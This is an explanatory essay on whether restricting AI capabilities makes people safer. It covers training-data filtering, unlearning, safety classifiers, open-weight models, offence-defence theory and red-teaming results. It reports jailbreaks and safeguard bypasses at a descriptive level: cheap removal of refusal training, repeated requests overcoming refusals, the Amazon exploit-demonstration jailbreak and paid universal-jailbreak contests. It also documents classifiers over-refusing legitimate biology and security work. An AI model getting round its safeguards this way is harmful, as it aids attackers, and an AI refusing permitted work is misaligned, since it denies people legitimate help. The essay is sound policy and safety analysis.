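# Does restricting what AI models can do make people safer? Effects on attackers, on defenders and on total risk

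## What is restricted, how, and for whom

A capability restriction is any measure that keeps some or all users from using a given ability of an AI model. AI companies and governments restrict abilities mainly in computer security and biology, where the strongest models now match or beat many specialists at particular tasks, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. The measures range from removing material from a model's training data to banning a company from offering the model.

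Most of these abilities are dual use, meaning that they serve defence as well as attack. For example, an employee cleaning an infected laptop has to ask how the malware stays on the machine after a restart, because deleting the program is useless if something on the disk relaunches it. A criminal who wants to copy the technique would ask the same question. In biology, a laboratory that makes a live vaccine must first grow the pathogen, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Both biology examples come from *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in which Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, explains why it blocks much legitimate biology.

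Refusing the malware question stops both the employee and the criminal, at least until the criminal finds another source. Whether such refusals make people safer depends on whether they reduce total risk, which is the expected harm from all attackers against all targets after both attackers and defenders have adjusted to the restriction. A defender here is anyone who prevents, detects or repairs harm, such as a company's security team or a vaccine researcher.

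### The kinds of restriction

The most fundamental restriction is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on text filtered to remove dual-use biology showed no loss of general ability and scored low on proxy questions for bioweapons knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text, designed to restore the knowledge. Filtering removes the ability for all users, vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. Restoring it requires retraining the model at length, switching to another model, or pasting in the missing text, which the user must already have. The developer must also choose what to omit before training starts, so filtering doesn't protect against dangers discovered later.

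Unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model, has so far mostly hidden that knowledge instead. In the experiments behind *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a small Llama model forget a set of facts, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of them and found that it recovered much of the rest. Most of the models recovered forgotten material even after harmless retraining. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result for hazardous knowledge. A few relevant samples restored what the model had lost, and biology samples also revived cyber knowledge. Unrelated text did not, so the two papers disagree about how easily the knowledge returns by accident. Both show that it can be restored deliberately, so unlearning keeps the ability from people who can only chat with the model, but not from those who have its files and a handful of relevant documents.

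Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 era, reported that OpenAI had cut rule-breaking answers by 82% and that users got around GPT-4's safeguards within a day of its release. One study undid the refusal training of Llama models, whose files anyone could download, for under $200. Those numbers are old, but downloadable models still have this weakness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. Most of those refusals concerned reverse engineering, which defenders use to study malware.

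The remaining measures control what passes in and out of the model, or who may use it, without changing the model itself. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Blocked requests went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (an arrangement called fallback), and users received a notice. The notice matters because users who know about a downgrade can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic had at first planned to weaken some answers about AI development without telling anyone. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, it dropped that plan within about a day, after researchers protested.

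A classifier blocks requests that look dangerous, whatever the user's purpose. People can still get help with such requests if they trick the classifier or if the company exempts them. Exempting vetted users is called trusted access. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

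A company can also withhold a model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The programme had about 200 members, according to the trade publication SC Media. Nobody else could use the model, even for harmless tasks. Governments can go further and prohibit access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the end of the month. Such an order affects only companies that the government can reach, and not copies of a model already stored in another country.

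### How a safety classifier draws its line

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three kinds of cybersecurity request. Benign requests have no plausible bad use. Ambiguous requests plainly concern security but could be defensive, such as a request to find vulnerabilities in some code. Harmful requests are clearly dangerous, such as a request to build a chain of exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into systems. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block both ambiguous and harmful requests.

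In effect, a classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. If the scores were perfect, this threshold would sit exactly between benign and ambiguous requests. But some harmful requests, particularly disguised ones, score as nearly harmless. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower, which also blocks a band of requests it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin. The margin allows the classifier to stop harmful requests that look somewhat safer than they are.

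Widening the margin catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work, because both kinds of request fall in the same range of scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million security requests include 1,000 from attackers. A narrow margin that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's stops 900 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A wider margin that blocks 99% and 5% stops 990 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. The wider margin stops 90 more malicious requests but adds about 40,000 false refusals, meaning legitimate requests that a system refuses, blocks or answers in a weakened form. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each of the 90 would have done, which no classifier measures.

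Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. A writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model. Anthropic said downgrades affected under 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people writing code or letters, whose requests were nowhere near the restricted topics. Biologists were affected much more, because Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

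The wording of the malware question is poor evidence of whether the request is legitimate. The question touches three entries in a more detailed list from Anthropic. The list classes malware reverse engineering as benign and prohibits improving a piece of malware outright. It puts persistence, which means surviving a restart, under "high-risk dual use", a category the company blocks until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in its context, meaning who is doing the work and on whose authority. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from Risky Business' security newsletter, attributes the difference to the user's intent. A classifier that sees only text has poor evidence of the user's identity, authority or intent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes this problem,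 which the company met when commercial models blocked its analysis of an attack on its own systems.

Under the list's rule for vulnerability finding, Anthropic aims to block the discovery of flaws only if other widely available models cannot find them. The rule is based on uplift, which is how much better someone does with the model than with the best substitute, meaning another model, tool or skill that gives them the same ability. Anthropic therefore has to update what it blocks whenever a competing model improves.

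Developers can also improve the classifier itself, so that it wrongly flags fewer harmless requests. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic's system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a wider safety margin and yet fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, which is possible only if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The number of false refusals at a given level of protection is therefore not fixed, and some of those in June 2026 resulted from launching early. Anthropic acknowledges this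 for biology, saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin, or sometimes from the ambiguous zone, so the answer is probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attack usually takes several different steps, and one such jailbreak can cover them all.

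Anthropic described the method that prompted the June export order as minor. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in calling the method minor, but the security experts who signed an open letter against the order also said that other models had similar abilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, the company acknowledges, flags more harmless coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it does not show how many attackers the classifier stops.

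Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. It adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could come by it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it scores zero and the scoring stops. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same output today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would seem to fall at or near the bottom of this scale, yet it still led to a government order and a stricter classifier.

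### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs only on the servers of its maker or of a cloud company. The company can filter and log every request, ban users, and change or withdraw the model at any time. An open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are free to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and alter it. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which the developer permanently loses once the weights are released. Clifford noted that changing a few lines of code can be enough to switch off a downloaded model's filters.

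Filtering training data is the partial exception, because it doesn't rely on an outer layer that someone could remove. It looks more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but it is hard to teach a model to understand programs without also teaching it to find flaws in them.

The effect of restricting a hosted model depends on how capable the downloadable (open-weight) models are. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reached a similar figure using a different index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude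 Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights were released in November, equalled the restricted Mythos 5, launched in June, on three simulated networks.

The safeguards on these models do little to prevent misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but AISI's testers also had little difficulty getting past the safeguards of the open-weight models they tried. Fasano and colleagues add that the same cyber abilities help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used an earlier GLM model running on its own machines to finish its blocked investigation.

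### Two simple positions

Blocking a dangerous request is a gain if the person blocked cannot get comparable help elsewhere and the legitimate users blocked alongside them lose little. People commonly count every such block as a gain, which is the natural way to read a figure like "over 99% blocked". Anthropic does not fully share this view, since it acknowledges that blocking also burdens legitimate users and scores a jailbreak relative to what other tools already offer.

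Opponents argue that restrictions bind only the law-abiding. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media during the June suspension that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". Risky Business calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should put their effort into better security. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers who run their own models can remove the safeguards, so filtering, refusals and guardrails may slow misuse only for a time. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, objected that the open letter's arguments contradicted each other and that Project Glasswing already kept Mythos's hacking abilities from most defenders, regardless of the order.

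For restrictions to limit only law-abiding people, attackers must already have a substitute about as good as the restricted model and lose little by switching to it. Substitutes lag four to seven months behind, so many attackers do not yet have one for the newest abilities. The value of that delay depends on how much defenders can fix before it ends and whether the same restriction slows them too.

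## What theory says about when a restriction lowers total risk

A restriction stops some attackers and slows some defenders. Theory can identify the quantities that determine which effect is larger, though not the size of either. The most direct attempt is *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), which examines when society should restrict an AI capability instead of dealing with the harm later.

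### The Misuse Chain and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, an attacker acquires the necessary capabilities, from AI and elsewhere. Then the misuse causes harm. Finally, other people respond, for instance by prosecuting the attacker or compensating the victim. Society can intervene at any stage. With phishing emails, for example, an AI developer could stop its model from writing them, an email provider could filter them out, and the police could arrest the senders.

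Nearly every attempt to prevent misuse also hinders some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. This tradeoff is usually worst for restrictions on capabilities. The earliest interventions tend to be the least precise, because the developer sees little more than the request, while the police, who act later, know what the person did with the answer.

They assess the tradeoff with two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use:

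Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Harm and value here include effects on third parties. If academics lose access to a model, for example, the public loses their scrutiny of it. The Targetedness Ratio compares what the restriction does to misuse with what it does to use:

Targetedness Ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

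True positives are the percentage of misuses that the restriction catches. False positives are the percentage of legitimate uses that it catches. The last two terms measure how much harm or value the restriction removes from the cases it catches. A fallback, for instance, removes only part of a legitimate request's value.

The 2023 preprint defines this second ratio inconsistently. In words, Anderljung and Hazell define it as the percentage fall in use value divided by the percentage fall in harm, which would make a low ratio good. But their formula, shown above, puts misuse on top, and they later treat a high ratio as desirable. The formula is the version to use, because they go on to multiply the two ratios, and the product equals the harm prevented divided by the value lost only if misuse is on top. A product above 1 means that the harm prevented exceeds the value lost, before counting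 the cost of running the restriction.

The narrow margin of the invented classifier from the previous section blocked 90% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones, while the wider margin blocked 99% and 5%. If 1,000 in a million requests are malicious, and a block removes the whole harm or value of a request, the narrow margin is worthwhile when a malicious request does more than about 11 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The wider margin is better than no classifier when the harm is more than about 50 times the good. But widening the margin blocks 444 more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. If malicious requests were 100 times as harmful as legitimate ones are useful, widening would therefore be a mistake, even though either margin would be better than no classifier. A developer has to assess each tightening separately.

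Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that favour restricting a capability:

- Interventions at the later stages do not work well enough.
- The potential harm from misuse is large.
- The developer or government can restrict the capability in a targeted way, with little effect on legitimate use.

In a shorter version, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell say that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of the three conditions hold, so the conditions are not a strict checklist. The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), keeps all three and adds DNA order screening as an example of a restriction outside AI.

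In two of Anderljung and Hazell's cases, some conditions favour restriction and others count against it. One is MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that penalised toxicity, and within hours a 2015 MacBook had produced a list of over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. A chemical attack could do severe harm, and defending every possible target is hard. A developer could also restrict such a program quite precisely by hosting it, filtering out molecules above a certain toxicity and approving exceptions for people who work on countermeasures. Anderljung and Hazell concede that attackers could build their own version from public data and software, as the makers of MegaSyn did, but think reducing the number of attackers is still worthwhile.

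Phishing is a worse candidate for blocking, because a phishing email can look just like a marketing email. For phishing, the paper favors measures that keep the model available but make later stages work better, such as logging suspicious requests and investigating users who make them repeatedly.

### A break-even example

The two ratios compare misuse with every benefit of a model, including help with novels and tax returns. Total risk covers only harm from attacks. Some legitimate uses help defenders prevent that harm, and blocking them makes the remaining attacks more likely to succeed.

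An invented example shows how large this second effect has to be to cancel the first. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. A company then restricts a model that both attackers and defenders use. A fifth of the attackers, who make 200 of the attempts, have no substitute. The restriction stops 80% of their attempts, or 160, which leaves 840. Defenders without the model take longer to patch (repair) their software, so a larger share of the remaining attempts may succeed.

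| Attackers without a substitute | Attempts left | Success rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000 | 5% | $50 million |
| 20% | 840 | 5% | $42 million |
| 20% | 840 | 5.5% | $46.2 million |
| 20% | 840 | 6% | $50.4 million |
| 5% | 960 | 5% | $48 million |
| 5% | 960 | 5.5% | $52.8 million |

With 840 attempts left, the success rate would have to rise to 5.95%, an increase of about 19%, before attacks produced the original 50 successes. Above that rate, the restriction does net harm. If only 5% of attackers lack a substitute, 960 attempts remain and the break-even rate is 5.21%, an increase of about 4%. If slower patching raised the success rate to 5.5%, the restriction would still reduce successful attacks in the first case but would increase them in the second.

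More generally, let *s* be the share of attempts that come from attackers without a substitute, and *b* the share of those attempts that the restriction stops. The break-even success rate is the old rate divided by (1 − *s* × *b*), and it doesn't depend on the cost per attack. A better classifier raises *b* but not *s*, so when *s* is small, even a high blocking rate can leave risk almost unreduced. With *s* at 5% and an old rate of 5%, raising *b* from 80% to 99% moves the break-even rate only from 5.21% to 5.26%.

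The example assumes that all attackers are equally competent, but those without a substitute are probably less skilled, so their attempts would have failed more often. If each of the 160 blocked attempts had only a 2% chance of success, the restriction would prevent about three successful attacks instead of eight, and a rise of only about 7% in the success rate of the remaining attempts would cancel the gain. The example also assumes that attackers who have a substitute carry on as before, but many would have to use a weaker model and would succeed less often, which favours restriction. It also ignores time, although substitutes improve every few months. The values of *s*, *b* and the success rate are all hard to measure.

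Rare catastrophes are a much bigger omission. If the example included a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $100 billion, the expected cost of that attack would be $100 million a year, twice that of all the ordinary attacks together, even though it would not happen in most years. If the restriction reduces that chance by a tenth, it saves $10 million, far more than the $0.4 million it loses on ordinary attacks when the success rate reaches 6%. If slower defence instead raises the chance by a tenth, the extra $10 million exceeds the $3.8 million saved at 5.5%. Data on ordinary attacks give little indication of which would happen. This problem is most serious for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could outweigh everything else.

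### How the balance changes as both sides improve

How much the success rate rises depends on how much the ability helped each side. Scholars of war have long studied a version of this question as the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that, for cyberattacks and ground invasions, growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

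Their cyberattack model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains *N* flaws. Over some period the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each at random. On average the attacker is left with:

expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender search equally hard. If each finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 at eight each, and to zero at ten. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws when they search a little, so the defender repairs few of the ones the attacker finds. It falls once both search so much that the defender has already repaired most of them.

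A restriction that slows both sides equally moves them back along this curve. If each side finds three flaws instead of four, the expected number of zero-days falls from 2.4 to 2.1, but if each finds six instead of eight, it rises from 1.6 to 2.4. The same restriction can therefore help while tools for finding flaws are weak and do harm once they are strong. When the tools are strong, the result also depends heavily on which side the restriction slows. Starting from eight flaws each, slowing only the attacker to six lowers the expected number of zero-days from 1.6 to 1.2, while slowing only the defender to six doubles it to 3.2.

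The model makes some large simplifications. It assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the period, whereas real companies write new code every day, so defenders need to repair flaws faster than programmers introduce them. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender, because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero-day. For this reason they called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. A restriction could reduce this overlap if it pushes attackers onto a different AI model from the one defenders use, though how much AI models differ in the flaws they find would have to be measured.

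The advantage eventually shifts to defence only if defenders can also cover all or nearly all routes of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can do this. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the expected number of hits. In such a conflict, limiting both sides helps the defender at any level of investment.

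More recently, *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) also casts doubt on whether investment in AI eventually favours the defender. In its model, AI helps the attacker partly by eroding what the defender's AI achieves. The more the defender has invested, the more there is to erode, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing more. In the zero-day model, by contrast, extra effort favours the defender once both sides find enough of the flaws. An extra unit of effort is worth four times as much to the attacker as to the defender when each side finds two flaws out of ten, but only a quarter as much when each finds eight. One reason for the difference may be that a repaired flaw stays repaired, while an attacker can learn to evade an AI system that watches for intruders.

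In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, because people use the term for the cost of attacking, the extent of the damage, the incentive to strike and several other things. He argues that the aim is to push the balance further towards defence, whichever side it favours now. By the same reasoning, a restriction that slows defenders more than attackers raises total risk, even if attackers already have the advantage.

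### When shared knowledge helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied the same problem for the publication of research. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Restricting a capability is the opposite of publishing knowledge, so their analysis applies in reverse.

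Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A restriction therefore works mainly on people of middling ability, since an expert intelligence agency doesn't need the help and a complete novice couldn't use it. More people fall in the zone when the knowledge is easier to use. Ready-made code for exploiting a flaw brings in people with almost no skill, and an AI agent that carries out the attack itself presumably would too.

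For defenders, it also matters whether a fix exists and how much it costs to spread. A software company can often write a patch in weeks and send it automatically to every customer. By contrast, the only complete fix for a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003 was to give up master keys, building by building. The flaw let the holder of one ordinary key work out the key that opened every door. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so knowledge about making a similar virus would help defenders less. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs but would not have helped anyone build a better shelter.

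Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and warned AI researchers against adopting computer security's norm of openness. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, for example, and no software patch can remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. That reason applies less to models that find software flaws, because their misuse is itself a computer security problem. It may apply more to biology, where a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that offence has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

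They also reject the common argument for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Applied to AI models, this challenges the claim that a restriction is pointless because substitutes exist. If every developer releases a capability because its rivals will, the substitutes exist partly because of that reasoning. But the rule lowers risk only if the rivals follow it too. A developer that restricts its model while others release theirs still faces a small *s*.

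### Delay as time to adapt

If substitutes eventually arrive, a restriction can only delay attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments spread technology that favours defence and keep technology that favours catastrophic offence out of general circulation. They put much of AI's use in biology and against critical infrastructure in the offensive category, since an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders have overlooked. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model includes the same asymmetry, but defenders still gain the advantage once they can find nearly all the flaws.

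Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that misuse is a danger but thinks that trying to keep AI capabilities from spreading indefinitely would fail. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

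Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use it to help operators of power grids and hospitals rework their security, build the new abilities into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a large attack. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, so Toner supports limited restrictions. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that these preparations start sooner.

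A delay has little value if defenders do nothing with it. In the earlier example of a system with ten flaws, if only defenders have the model during the buffer and they repair six flaws, attackers who later obtain an equally good model can find at most four. If the restriction keeps the model from defenders too, they have to use weaker tools and may leave most of the flaws in place. They can still prepare in ways that need no AI, which Toner emphasises, but they lose one of the better means of using the delay.

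An early start does not always protect defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find cures for toxins designed with a somewhat weaker one. The leaders also lose their advantage if a field approaches a ceiling, where further improvements to models add little to performance. Toner herself warns that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. For hacking, the buffer is short at present, since open-weight models trail the leading ones by only a few months.

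### Open access and the defenders who do not patch

Joshua Saxe, who has long worked in computer security, thinks that defenders would gain more from open access than attackers would. His reasons, given in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), are that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more of the chips that run AI models, and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. In terms of the zero-day model, Saxe expects open access to raise *D* by much more than *A*.

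He also thinks attackers have less to gain, because skilled teams can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means, as companies discover when they hire testers to try. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* (June 2026), Saxe argued that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, the new models would already have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he saw none. This is reasonable evidence about the early months, but attackers need time to adopt new tools, and Saxe allows that evidence could one day justify locking a model down. He would offer hosted models widely and monitor them for abuse. He expects the monitoring to drive serious attackers to open-weight models instead. If he is right about that, *s* is small and restricting the hosted models achieves little.

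If attackers mostly get in through exposed login pages, old unpatched software and accounts with too many privileges, then fixing these weaknesses is more urgent for defenders than finding new flaws. Saxe agrees, and wants AI to work through this backlog. But a classifier that blocks the writing of exploits need not block an assistant that finds forgotten accounts or installs updates. How much a restriction hurts defenders depends on how much of this routine work it blocks by mistake, as well as on the advanced work it blocks on purpose.

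Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, challenge the assumption in theories of offence and defence that defenders will invest in security and use the resources they have. Many firms, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", invest very little. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. If a system's owner repairs nothing, *D* is zero and attackers can keep using every flaw they find. Defenders' greater numbers and larger supply of chips help such a firm only if someone uses them on its behalf.

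This neglect has made some economic sense. Skilled attackers are scarce and don't have time to attack every vulnerable firm, so an unremarkable firm could expect them to leave it alone. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by reducing the effort each additional attack takes. The break-even example assumed 1,000 attempts before the restriction. If open access let attackers make 2,000, the restriction's benefit would include the attempts it prevented as well as those it blocked.

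Firms that never used AI for defence also lose nothing directly when a company restricts it. Suppose half of the 50 successful attacks in the example hit such firms, and attacks on them remain as likely to succeed. If a fifth of attackers lack a substitute, attacks on the other firms would have to become about 38% more likely to succeed, instead of 19%, before the restriction did net harm. The indirect losses could be larger. Trailing-edge firms rely on products from companies such as Apple and Google, so they also suffer if a restriction slows those companies' search for flaws. Murphy and Stone note that many firms also run software of their own, which no supplier will repair for them. A restriction gives those firms only a delay, and Murphy and Stone expect most of them to invest in security only after an attack has done them serious damage.

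## Tests of whether restrictions stop attackers

The break-even formula includes *b*, the share of attempts that a restriction stops when the attacker has no substitute. Red-teaming comes closest to measuring it. In these tests, developers or governments have people attack a model's safeguards, then record how often these people succeed and how long they take.

### Classifiers against paid attackers

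Anthropic ran the first large test of this kind on a pair of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks each request and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off midway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. For instance, the rules allow an explanation of household chemicals but not advice on obtaining restricted ones.

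Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions. When Anthropic required the same detail as an unguarded model, the most successful participant had six answers across all their reports.

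But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues trained a less strict version, aimed at chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. This version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The attempts came from an automated collection, so the test did not measure how well the classifiers stop people who learn from each failure.

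The 95% figure is a proportion of jailbreak attempts, not of attackers, so it would be a mistake to use it as the value of *b*. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, someone who tried 14 times would probably succeed at least once. But one answer is seldom enough to build a weapon. If an attacker needed ten detailed answers and had a 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting them all would be about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation and acknowledge that it assumes the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption, which is why the tests concentrate on finding one.

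Later versions did better while refusing far less. The table shows the 2025 prototype and four systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested for Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The refusal rates come from different samples of conversations, so small differences between them mean little.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% | None in over 3,000 hours |
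| Same design, made usable | about 0.1% | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | about 0.1% | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper version with two stages | about 0.1% | None by paid participants, some by outside experts |
| Latest version | 0.05% | None in over 1,700 hours |

The system that went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak was therefore too strict to use. Once Anthropic relaxed the design enough to deploy it, people broke it in about the length of a short working week. The latest version is a real improvement because it refuses fewer requests than the usable early version and has withstood attacks for much longer. It also uses about one-fortieth of the computing needed by the version that reads request and answer together.

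Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who succeeds may therefore get worse help than a legitimate user. Because the two jailbreaks lowered the score by such different amounts, the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

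### Fable 5 and its rivals

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outside participants had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. An outside partner also sent the model single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none, even when the partner added each of 30 publicly known jailbreaks in turn. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic added the classifier in response to the Amazon report. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

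Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a series of offensive hacking tasks, and the classifiers kept it from making any progress. Nobody tried to get around the safeguards in that test. Blocked requests normally go to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had switched off this fallback, so they received no answer. With the fallback on, Fable 5 performs about as well on hacking tasks as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. An attacker who doesn't attempt a jailbreak therefore loses any advantage Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8 but can still get about as much help as Opus 4.8 gives.

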